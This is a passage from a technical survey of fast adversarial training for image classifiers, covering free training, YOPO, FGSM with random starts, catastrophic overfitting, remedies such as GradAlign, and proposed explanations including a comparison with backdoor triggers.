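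On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in just under 50 hours on a single machine with four GPUs (about 200 GPU-hours). At ε = 2/255 and m = 4, it correctly classified 64.4% of clean images and 43.4% of images attacked with 50 steps of PGD. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.0% and 0.05%. The earlier projects used ε = 16/255 and attacks aimed at a chosen class, so their accuracy is not comparable.

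At ε = 4/255, free training was faster than two-step PGD training but less accurate. It reached 60.2% clean and 31.9% robust accuracy in 3,016 minutes, while two-step PGD training reached 64.1% and 36.4% in 10,435. Free training of a larger network, ResNet-152, nearly matched the PGD results, with 64.4% and 36.0%, but took about 2.4 times as long as free training of the smaller one. At similar accuracy, free training therefore saved about 30% of the training time, compared with about 70% for the smaller network.

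### YOPO: attack steps in the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, kept many attack steps per update but made most of them cheaper. A perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. If f₀ is that layer's output, the chain rule splits the input gradient into two factors:

∇ₓL = p · ∂f₀/∂x, where p = ∂L/∂f₀

Computing p takes a full pass through the network, but the second factor involves only the first layer. YOPO computes p once, holds it fixed, and updates the perturbation n times using the first layer alone. It does this m times for each batch, adds up the weight gradients, and then updates the weights. YOPO-5-3 therefore updates the perturbation 15 times with five full passes.

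Zhang and colleagues derived this split from optimal control theory, treating the network's layers as moments in time and the attacker as an opponent who can act only at the first moment. Holding p fixed is an approximation, since p changes with the image. If the first layer is linear, ∂f₀/∂x is also constant, so the n inner steps all go in the same direction and amount to one longer step, clipped to the perturbation budget.

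Free training is nearly the same as YOPO with n = 1. They differ mainly in that free training updates the weights after every replay, whereas YOPO updates them only after it has finished with the batch. Zhang and colleagues delayed the update because they used momentum, which carries part of each weight update into the next. They found that accumulating momentum across several versions of the same images led to serious overfitting.

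They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, a budget of 8/255 and a test attack of 20 PGD steps:

| Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 89.7% | 43.9% | 1,574 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |

YOPO-5-3 took less than a fifth of the time of ten-step PGD, but much of the difference came from training for 40 epochs instead of 105. Each epoch took about 12 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and about 26 with PGD, so the method itself made training about 2.2 times as fast, and the shorter schedule made it another 2.6 times as fast. YOPO's small lead in robustness over free training disappeared when Shafahi and colleagues used the same network size and batch size as Zhang and colleagues. Free training with m = 10 then reached 48.03%, against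 47.98% for YOPO-5-3.

### FGSM from a random start

Free training takes FGSM steps of size ε and produces robust networks, but ordinary FGSM training at the same budget does not. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) looked for the reason in *Fast Is Better than Free*. They noticed that free training starts from a leftover perturbation instead of a clean image. A perturbation made for one image is unlikely to be a good starting point for another, so they guessed that any nonzero start would work.

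Their method, FGSM-RS, draws a new random start for every image in every batch:

δ ← a uniform random value between −ε and ε for each pixel value

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

The network then updates its weights on x + δ. Each update takes two passes, the same as in ordinary FGSM training. Tramèr and colleagues had used a random step in R+FGSM in 2017, but with a shorter gradient step and a more restricted set of starting points.

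The step size α determines how much of the budget the attack uses. With α = ε, a pixel's perturbation reaches the edge of the budget only if its random start has the same sign as the step, which happens half the time. Wong and colleagues chose α = 1.25ε, or 10/255 for a budget of 8/255, which takes 62.5% of the perturbations to the edge. With α = 2ε, every perturbation reaches the edge, and the random start affects only where the attack computes its gradient.

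They tested each choice on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet-18 and an attack of 50 PGD steps from ten random starts:

| Start of the FGSM step | Step size | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The second row supports their guess, since a leftover perturbation worked almost as well as a random one. The last row shows that a random start is not enough if the step is too long.

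Wong and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast and inexpensive training of ordinary networks. The first is a cyclic learning rate, which rises linearly from zero to a maximum during the first half of training and falls back to zero by the end. This schedule let CIFAR-10 networks finish training in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The second is half-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers in fewer bits so that suitable GPUs can process them faster.

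With both techniques, FGSM-RS needed 15 epochs and about six minutes on one GPU to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it took 15 epochs and about 12 hours on four GPUs:

| Training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet | ε | Clean | Robust (50 steps, ten starts) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| FGSM-RS | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
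| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

Robust accuracy was about the same for the two methods, but FGSM-RS gave up 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy.

### Savings from the attack and from the schedule

The most quoted comparison in *Fast Is Better than Free* is between six minutes for FGSM-RS and more than 80 hours for the PGD training of 2017. Wong and colleagues ran the older code on their own hardware and also applied the new techniques to the older methods, which makes it possible to separate the causes. These are the times needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the original training runs for comparison:

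| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, original | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, m = 8, original | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD, 7 steps, new techniques | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8, new techniques | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM-RS, new techniques | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

FGSM-RS was almost 800 times as fast as the original PGD training, but seven-step PGD with the new techniques was already about 280 times as fast. Training for fewer epochs accounted for a factor of about 20, and faster epochs, which used a smaller network and half-precision arithmetic, for about 14. Replacing seven attack steps with one added only a further factor of 2.8.

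The seconds per epoch in the last three rows are almost exactly in the ratio 8 : 1 : 2, as the pass counts predict. Free training had the shortest epochs, but it needed 80 of them and benefited least from the cyclic learning rate. FGSM-RS epochs took a quarter as long as PGD epochs, but FGSM-RS needed 1.5 times as many.

PGD training also produced a more robust model on the new schedule. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, 40 epochs of PGD training reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while 30 epochs of FGSM-RS reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. Their claim that FGSM-RS is as effective as PGD training therefore holds against the 45.8% PGD result published in 2017, but not against PGD training with the same improvements.

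Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, kept the schedule fixed. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with an L2 budget, using a normalized gradient step in place of the sign:

| Training | Hours on two GPUs | Hours on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 attack steps | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 attack step from a random start | 2.9 | 1.1 |
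| Ordinary | 1.2 | 0.7 |

On two GPUs, training with one step instead of seven was about three times as fast. Quadrupling the number of GPUs sped up seven-step training by about as much, but increased the total from 18 GPU-hours to 24. The one-step network was more accurate than the seven-step network under small perturbations but less accurate under large ones. Pan and Yao (2026) later found a similar difference in time in *FastAT Benchmark*, where 100 epochs took 1,902 seconds with FGSM-RS and 6,954 with PGD training.

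On ImageNet, mixed precision accounts for part of FGSM-RS's speed advantage over free training. Free training took 52 hours in single precision and 39 in mixed precision, while FGSM-RS took 14.6 and 12.1. FGSM-RS is therefore 3.2 times as fast when both use mixed precision, and 4.3 times as fast when only FGSM-RS does.

Another part comes from image size. Wong and colleagues trained on shrunken images for the first 12 epochs and on full-size images only for the last three, which took about 96 minutes each. All 15 epochs at full size would have taken about 24 hours. When they gave free training the same schedule and the same computing time at ε = 4/255, its robust accuracy fell to 27.8%, below the 30.2% of FGSM-RS. However, they had not tuned the schedule for free training, and they caution against concluding that the two methods are incompatible.

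### Why the result surprised researchers

Earlier experiments had given researchers good reason to dismiss FGSM training. The ImageNet networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained in 2016 resisted single-step attacks but not iterative ones. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. It was 95.1% accurate under FGSM but 0.0% accurate under seven steps of PGD, and they concluded that training should use the strongest possible attack. Shafahi and colleagues still wrote in 2019 that training on FGSM, with or without a random step, protected only against non-iterative attacks.

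The FGSM-RS results suggested that a defender can train on a weak attack, even though testing a network still requires a strong one. Masked gradients had made one-step training look successful before, so Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks with a method that computes robust accuracy exactly, without an attack. At ε = 0.1, verified accuracy was 96.8% for the network trained with FGSM-RS and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD, which rules out masking as the explanation for those networks' robustness at that ε. Exact verification was too slow for larger values of ε or for CIFAR-10, so the evidence in those cases still comes from PGD attacks.

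Wong and colleagues suggested that earlier attempts failed because the training perturbations covered too little of the budget. FGSM from a clean image changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, and R+FGSM changes it by ε or not at all, so the network never trains on changes in between. Free training is a counterexample to at least the strict version of this idea. It starts from zero and takes steps of exactly ε, so it also changes each pixel value by only −ε, 0 or +ε, yet its networks resist PGD.

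A network trained with FGSM-RS could also suddenly lose all its robustness during training, a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that FGSM-RS succeeds because the network can recover its robustness after such a loss, not because the random start prevents the loss.

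## Catastrophic overfitting observed and measured, 2020 and 2021

Wong and colleagues saw FGSM training fail in the same way under many settings. The network first became reasonably robust. Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD dropped to 0%, while it still classified FGSM images correctly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to the training attack. Starting the attack from the unperturbed image, taking too large a step, and using certain learning rate schedules or numbers of epochs all made it more likely.

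### A collapse within one epoch

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a collapse in a ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy on test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

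Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse. It was 85.2% for the collapsed FGSM network in Wong and colleagues' comparison, but only 71.1% when they stopped training just before the collapse. Robust accuracy at that earlier point was 38.9%, well below the 46.1% of FGSM-RS. To detect the collapse, they ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch. One batch is enough because robust accuracy also falls to zero on the training images.

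How well training works also depends partly on chance. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Wong and colleagues trained ten networks with the R+FGSM attack of 2017, and robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points. With FGSM-RS, it averaged 86.2% and varied by less than one point.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) followed one collapse batch by batch during the 71st epoch of an FGSM-RS run. After 240 batches, accuracy under seven-step PGD began to fall and accuracy under FGSM began to rise. The squared norm of the input gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier level, while the perturbations that PGD found became smaller.

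After 200 epochs, Kim and colleagues' FGSM-RS networks correctly classified 84.5% of clean test images but 95.1% of images perturbed by FGSM. When they attacked only the images that the networks had classified correctly, accuracy under FGSM was 84.4%. FGSM must therefore have corrected mistakes on about 11% of the images. This is the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw in 2016.

Shrinking perturbations can also reveal a collapse. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) uses a multi-step attack whose perturbation is a weighted average of corners of the permitted box. If the gradient's signs change between steps, the corners partly cancel and the perturbation shrinks. In an FGSM training run at 8/255, this attack's perturbations shrank as PGD accuracy fell. Two steps of the attack were enough to detect the collapse, although they fooled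 the network only 16% of the time.

### Slow overfitting in multi-step training

Networks trained with PGD can also lose robustness, but more gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100, but fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while its accuracy on attacked training images kept improving.

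Robust overfitting lowers accuracy under the attack used in training, but only on test images. Catastrophic overfitting can also be detected on the training images, but this requires a stronger attack than the one used in training.

FGSM-RS can suffer from both catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with its recommended step of 10/255 on their longer schedule, the network eventually collapsed. A step of 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy still fell from a peak of 46.3% to 40.2%.

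### What the random start contributes

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested Wong and colleagues' idea that networks also need to train on changes smaller than ε. They trained with ten-step PGD but pushed every pixel's change out to exactly +ε or −ε before each weight update. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so a network can become robust without training on smaller changes.

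They argued instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. If the random start does not affect the gradient's sign, the average square of a pixel's final change under FGSM-RS is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

The square root of this gives a typical change of 0.82ε for α = ε, 0.89ε for the recommended α = 1.25ε, and the full ε for α = 2ε, the step size that had failed at 8/255. A shorter perturbation helps because, by the second-order expansion, the error of the linear estimate grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length.

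At a budget of 8/255, 0.89ε is about 7/255. If length is what matters, ordinary FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work as well as FGSM-RS. It did, reaching 45.4% robust accuracy against 45.6% for FGSM-RS, while FGSM with the full 8/255 step reached 36.4%. All three figures are for networks saved before any collapse.

Shortening the perturbation raises the budget at which catastrophic overfitting begins but does not prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on CIFAR-10 at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255. Ordinary FGSM worked up to 6/255 and FGSM-RS up to 9/255, but at 10/255 FGSM-RS ended with 0% robust accuracy. Early stopping recovered only part of the lost robustness. At 16/255, FGSM-RS with early stopping reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD.

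Perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation. On ImageNet at 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs and ended with 0.1% robust accuracy, while ordinary FGSM, with its longer perturbations, reached 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat this experiment with other random seeds. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) provides stronger evidence. Omitting the final clipping step from FGSM-RS can only lengthen perturbations at a given step size, yet it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 43.6% to 47.6%, and training worked up to 11/255 instead of 8/255.

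### Gradient alignment

To measure local linearity, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the direction of the input gradient at an image and at a random point nearby:

gradient alignment = E[ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is uniform random noise between −ε and ε for each pixel value, and the average is over images and noise. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and about 0 if the two gradients are usually perpendicular.

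In their ResNet-18, alignment was about 0.85 before training. At the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in similar directions.

Catastrophic overfitting also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer of four small filters, trained with FGSM at 10/255, so it requires neither depth nor a huge number of weights. The network collapsed around epoch 6. One of the four filters had turned into a Laplace filter, which responds to differences between a pixel and its neighbors and so amplifies noise. The filter's weights kept growing after the collapse. Setting these weights to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

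A network with only one filter shows how this can happen. The filter looks at many patches of the image, and a ReLU unit for each patch is either on or off. Let aᵢ be 1 if the unit for patch i is on for the clean image and 0 if it is off, and let bᵢ be the same for the noisy image. If uᵢ is the weight that connects the unit to the output, then

alignment = Σ uᵢ² aᵢ bᵢ / √( Σ uᵢ² aᵢ · Σ uᵢ² bᵢ )

Suppose there are 1,000 patches with equal weights, and 20 units are on for the clean image. With noise, 500 are on, including ten of the original 20. The alignment is then 10/√(20 × 500), or 0.1. The Laplace filter behaved much like this, since most of its units were off for clean images and faint noise switched on nearly half.

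Random initial weights do not cause this problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that, for a one-layer network with many filters and patches, alignment before training is at least 0.5 for any budget and close to 1 for small budgets. This helps explain why FGSM training starts well. In deep networks, however, they could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

### GradAlign and its cost

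If lost alignment makes FGSM fail, keeping the gradients aligned should prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign to the loss on FGSM images:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. GradAlign draws η at random, so it does not need LLR's search for the worst departure from linearity.

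The penalty still requires a lot of computation. Training needs its gradient with respect to the weights, but the penalty is itself made of derivatives with respect to the pixels, so this gradient involves mixed second derivatives, ∂²L/∂θ∂x. Ordinary FGSM training avoids them by treating the perturbation as fixed. Software can compute this gradient by backpropagating through the backward pass, a technique called double backpropagation, without storing a derivative for every pair of weight and pixel.

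Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that training with GradAlign took about three times as long as ordinary FGSM training. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, 200 epochs took 3.2 hours with FGSM-RS, 11.1 with seven-step PGD and 13.6 with GradAlign, which made GradAlign slower than the multi-step training that single-step methods are supposed to replace.

It prevented the collapse. The table gives clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, averaged over five runs without early stopping. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps from each of ten starts.

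| Training (clean / robust accuracy) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% / 0.0% | 73.8% / 0.0% | 91.4% / 0.0% | 88.7% / 0.0% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.3% / 45.1% | 72.2% / 0.0% | 95.4% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% / 47.6% | 58.5% / 28.9% | 92.4% / 42.1% | 88.5% / 24.0% |
| Free, m = 8 | 77.9% / 45.9% | 48.1% / 0.0% | 75.3% / 43.2% | 18.5% / 18.5% |
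| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% / 48.4% | 68.7% / 9.9% | 92.7% / 47.3% | 92.7% / 14.3% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 81.2% / 47.8% | 61.4% / 29.8% | 92.5% / 47.0% | 87.1% / 31.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% / 50.0% | 60.3% / 33.2% | 91.9% / 52.1% | 84.5% / 38.3% |

All the methods did about equally well at budgets up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. At larger budgets, free training and two-step PGD could fail as well. The 9.9% for two-step PGD has a standard deviation of 14 points because the method collapsed in some runs but not others. Free training at 12/255 on SVHN produced a classifier that gave every image the same label.

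GradAlign helped only where training would otherwise have collapsed, and ten-step PGD remained more robust in every comparison. On ImageNet, at perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 4/255, ordinary FGSM did not collapse and GradAlign did not improve robustness.

The figures for 16/255 may be too high. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of FGSM with GradAlign from 47.6% to 44.5%, a normal difference between the two attacks. At 16/255, it reduced it from 28.9% to 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also chose λ using the test sets, although at 16/255 any value between 0.25 and 4 worked nearly as well as the best one.

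Other penalties on the input gradient also helped. FGSM training with the curvature penalty from CURE reached 47.3% at 8/255 and 25.4% at 16/255. Penalizing the gradient's size gave 46.7% at 8/255 but only 13.6% at 16/255, where results varied widely between runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign did better because it depends only on the gradients' directions.

### Mistakes partway along the step

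Kim and colleagues examined the points between the clean image and the end of the FGSM step. In a collapsed network, they found images that the network classified correctly at both ends but incorrectly somewhere in between, which they called decision boundary distortion. For example, the network classified one picture of a dog correctly after the full step but misclassified it after a shorter one.

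To measure it, they took the images that a network classified correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, tested 100 points along the step for each image, and recorded the share of images with at least one mistake. In an FGSM-RS run at 8/255, this share rose at epoch 22, just as PGD accuracy fell. By epoch 45 the mistakes had disappeared and the network was robust again, but after about epoch 72 the mistakes returned for good. In networks trained with two-step PGD, the share stayed at zero.

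This is consistent with the smaller perturbations that PGD finds after a collapse. The FGSM training loss is computed only at the end of the step, so it does nothing to prevent this.

Their remedy still computes a single gradient but tests perturbations of several lengths. It divides the full perturbation into c equal parts and runs a forward pass at each division. The network then trains on the image with the shortest perturbation that causes a misclassification, or with the full perturbation if none does. If the network already misclassifies the clean image, it trains on that image. The checks take little time because they need no further backward passes.

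| Training on CIFAR-10, 200 epochs, 8/255 | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| Several lengths, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

Testing several perturbation lengths prevented the collapse but added 0.7 hours of training. Training with two-step PGD took only slightly longer and produced more robust networks. The networks trained with the new method classified nearly 100% of training images correctly under a seven-step PGD attack, so their low accuracy on test images looks like robust overfitting.

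Early in training, most images need little or no perturbation to cause a mistake, so the average perturbation starts small and grows. To check whether this growth alone explained the benefit, Kim and colleagues trained FGSM-RS with a budget that matched the average in each epoch but was the same for every image, and training still collapsed. Choosing the length separately for each image therefore matters, which is further evidence that average length is not the full explanation.

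Networks can collapse without making mistakes partway along the step. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained networks on a single step of DeepFool, which uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the class boundary and sets its step length to match. These networks also collapsed, but longer perturbations still did more damage than shorter ones. The attack failed because its steps had become too short. A variable step length therefore does not prevent collapse if the network can distort the estimate used to set it.

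### Recovery through brief PGD training

Most researchers test robustness once per epoch, which can hide a short collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested the robustness of two FGSM-RS runs every ten batches during the last five of 30 epochs. Both suddenly lost robustness. One recovered within a few batches and was robust at the end of training, while the other never recovered.

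They attribute the success of FGSM-RS to this recovery. The random start usually lets the attack find a harmful direction again, but does so less reliably as training continues. On a 100-epoch schedule, all 25 FGSM-RS runs suffered a lasting collapse by epoch 70.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues removed the random start and trained with PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped. The network collapsed repeatedly, recovered each time and ended up robust. Collapses were much rarer when they put the random start back, so it does help to prevent them, as expected from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation.

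The resulting method, FastAdv+, checks PGD accuracy on a random validation batch every 20 batches. If accuracy has fallen by more than ten percentage points since the last check, the network trains on ten-step PGD for the next 20 batches. Otherwise it trains with FGSM-RS. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, FastAdv+ reached 48.4% robust accuracy in 28 minutes. A 30-epoch FGSM-RS run reached 46.1% in 12 minutes, and PGD training reached 51.7% in 166 minutes. Using FastAdv+ for the first 70 epochs and PGD after that raised robust accuracy to 53.1%, in 41 minutes.

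Li and colleagues tested a network immediately after its recovery to check whether it had become robust only to PGD. Its accuracy was between 38.7% and 41.1% under four attacks, including FAB, so the robustness was real. The quick recovery suggests that a collapsed network differs from one that was never robust, because 20 batches of PGD training could not make an ordinary network robust.

### The missing cause

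By 2021, researchers had good evidence that a network loses its local linearity when it collapses under FGSM training. The link is more than a correlation, because using GradAlign to keep the gradients aligned prevented the collapse even at 32/255. But nobody had explained why a network with an alignment of 0.95 would lose nearly all of it within an epoch. The noisy filter explains the loss in one tiny network, but not why training produced that filter. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli wrote that the cause remained unclear.

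## Explanations of catastrophic overfitting, 2022 to 2026

Since 2021, researchers have looked for the cause of catastrophic overfitting in the training images, the information that perturbations carry, particular weights, and the path of the weights during training. Correlations are weak evidence because so much changes at once in a collapse. The most useful experiments cause or prevent a collapse by changing one thing.

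### Adding an easy feature to the images

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, proposed that the collapse is a learning shortcut. Robust features are hard to learn, and once FGSM stops working, a network can lower its loss with easier, fragile ones. Nobody can list the robust and fragile features of real photographs, so they added an artificial feature of known strength to CIFAR-10:

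x̃ = x + β·v(y)

Here v(y) is a coarse pattern of +1s and −1s, the same for every image in class y, and β is how much it changes each pixel value. An attacker can cancel the pattern completely if ε is at least β.

One study used FGSM to train a variant of ResNet-18 on images with an added pattern of strength β. At attack budgets ε of 4/255 and 6/255, training on the original images does not collapse. Training on the modified images did not collapse either when β was much smaller or much larger than ε, but robust accuracy fell to zero when β was close to ε. A weak pattern is useless under attack, so the network ignores it, and a strong pattern is enough for robust classification on its own. At intermediate strengths, the network has to combine the pattern with the rest of the image.

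Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which features the networks used by comparing their performance on images carrying the pattern for their own class, no pattern, or the pattern for another class, using β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255. A network trained without attacks relied on the pattern alone, and a PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the picture. The FGSM-trained network also used both until about epoch 8, when its robust accuracy dropped to zero and it began to rely on the pattern alone.

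The curvature of the loss rose steeply before epoch 8 under both kinds of training. It then stabilized under PGD training but ended up 100 times as high under FGSM training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues infer that combining the two kinds of features makes the network more nonlinear, which eventually makes FGSM fail. Once FGSM fails, nothing in the training discourages fragile features.

A control experiment provides the best evidence for this. Before adding the patterns, they removed the part of each image that overlapped with the patterns, so that the picture could no longer interfere with them. The labels were just as easy to read from the patterns as before, but curvature stayed low and none of the tested combinations of β and ε caused a collapse. An easy feature therefore causes a collapse only if it interacts with the other features.

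The added patterns also caused collapses on other datasets, in a larger network, and with L2 budgets. It is less clear which features cause collapse in unmodified photographs. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy after FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0% at 8/255, but accuracy remained 0.0% at 16/255, so fine detail can be only part of the cause.

### Perturbations that carry the label

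*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a collapsed ResNet-18 that classified 75.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 99.3% of FGSM images. The perturbations must have helped the network, because it should have classified both sets about equally well if the perturbations had merely become meaningless. The effect is an extreme case of label leaking, and He, Li and colleagues call it self-fitting because the network has learned to use information that its own weights put into the perturbation.

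To test this, they gave every image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and checked whether the network then predicted it. An ordinary network should predict that label less than 10% of the time, since FGSM moves the image away from the label it is given. The rate was over 90% in a network that had collapsed at a budget of 16/255, and about 40% in one that had collapsed at 8/255. At 16/255, the perturbation almost determines the prediction, regardless of the image. For one test image, the probability of the given label fell as the step grew, as it would under a working attack, but rose again near the full step.

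Much of this ability depended on one of the 64 channels (filter outputs) in the first layer. Removing the channel with the most variable output cut accuracy on FGSM images from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy under PGD stayed close to zero. When He and colleagues continued training without that channel, the network regained its robustness for some epochs before collapsing again.

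They also showed that training can collapse with attacks that use more than one gradient. At 16/255, it collapsed when seven steps of PGD set the starting point for the FGSM step. Multi-step training also collapsed if each step was 12/255 or longer, regardless of the number of steps.

Self-fitting explains the high accuracy under FGSM better than it explains the start of the collapse. The success rate with random labels rose gradually with further training, as one would expect if the network learns self-fitting after FGSM has begun to fail. The collapse also does not require perturbations computed from the true label. Wang and Zhang's Step-LL training did not use the true label, and it left a network just as vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

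### Large weights in a few places

In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where the collapse begins. They trained a network with FGSM-RS at 16/255, made small random changes to the weights of one layer at a time, and measured how much the loss changed. When the network was most robust, its early layers were less sensitive to these changes than its later ones. As it collapsed, sensitivity rose first in the early layers and ended up highest there. The largest singular values of the early layers' filters, which measure how strongly a filter can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

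In "Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting" (2024), Lin et al. attribute catastrophic overfitting to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", large weights in the early layers that protect only against single-step attacks. To test this, they deleted weights from the first five layers of an affected network. Deleting the smallest weights had little effect. Deleting the largest 10% cut accuracy under FGSM by 22 percentage points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. The same deletion in layers 14 to 17 had less effect.

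This is good evidence that the network needs these weights to withstand FGSM, and it agrees with He and colleagues' finding of a single channel. But the network must also have lost robust features, as the networks in the added-pattern experiments did. If the large weights were only hiding a robust network, deleting them should have brought back much more than 2.65%. Lin and colleagues do not explain why the large weights form.

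Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, located the change in the network's activations instead of its weights. In collapsed networks, a few channels responded very differently to clean and attacked images. Switching off these channels let the network classify many of the attacked images correctly, but the attacks had been computed on the intact network, so this does not show that the altered network was robust.

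Their training experiments are more convincing. Penalizing the difference in activations at one point in a ResNet-18 prevented a collapse at 12/255, but the same penalty at four other points either failed to prevent it or stopped the network from learning. Increasing the difference in selected channels caused a collapse at 8/255, where this training method is normally stable.

### The comparison with backdoors

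In a backdoor attack, someone adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the trained network assigns any image with the trigger to a chosen class. "Unlearnable" datasets are related. Every image keeps its correct label but has a faint added perturbation that is easier to learn than the image's content, so a network trained on them does badly on clean images.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a collapsed network has learned a weak trigger of this kind. They claim that its FGSM perturbations contain a pattern common to all images of a class. In their main test, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a penalty to the training loss when an image's perturbation was close to its class average. The penalty raised the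 final accuracy of FGSM-RS at 16/255 under 50 steps of PGD from 0.0% to 21.0%. It also prevented collapses on CIFAR-100 and with a second network.

As printed, the penalty depends on the weights only through a sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the code must use a substitute for that derivative. It would be useful to know how much of the effect comes from the substitute.

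Another measurement by Zhao and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the claim. Perturbations for different classes formed distinct groups before the collapse but overlapped completely afterward, although a pattern common to each class should have kept the groups apart. Zhao and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the gradient now runs through a separate pathway in the network, and think that the triggers make up only a small part of the perturbation. The random-label results of He and colleagues allow a simpler explanation, in which the perturbation reveals the label through a pattern that differs from image to image. The network could decode such a pattern without a trigger shared by the class.

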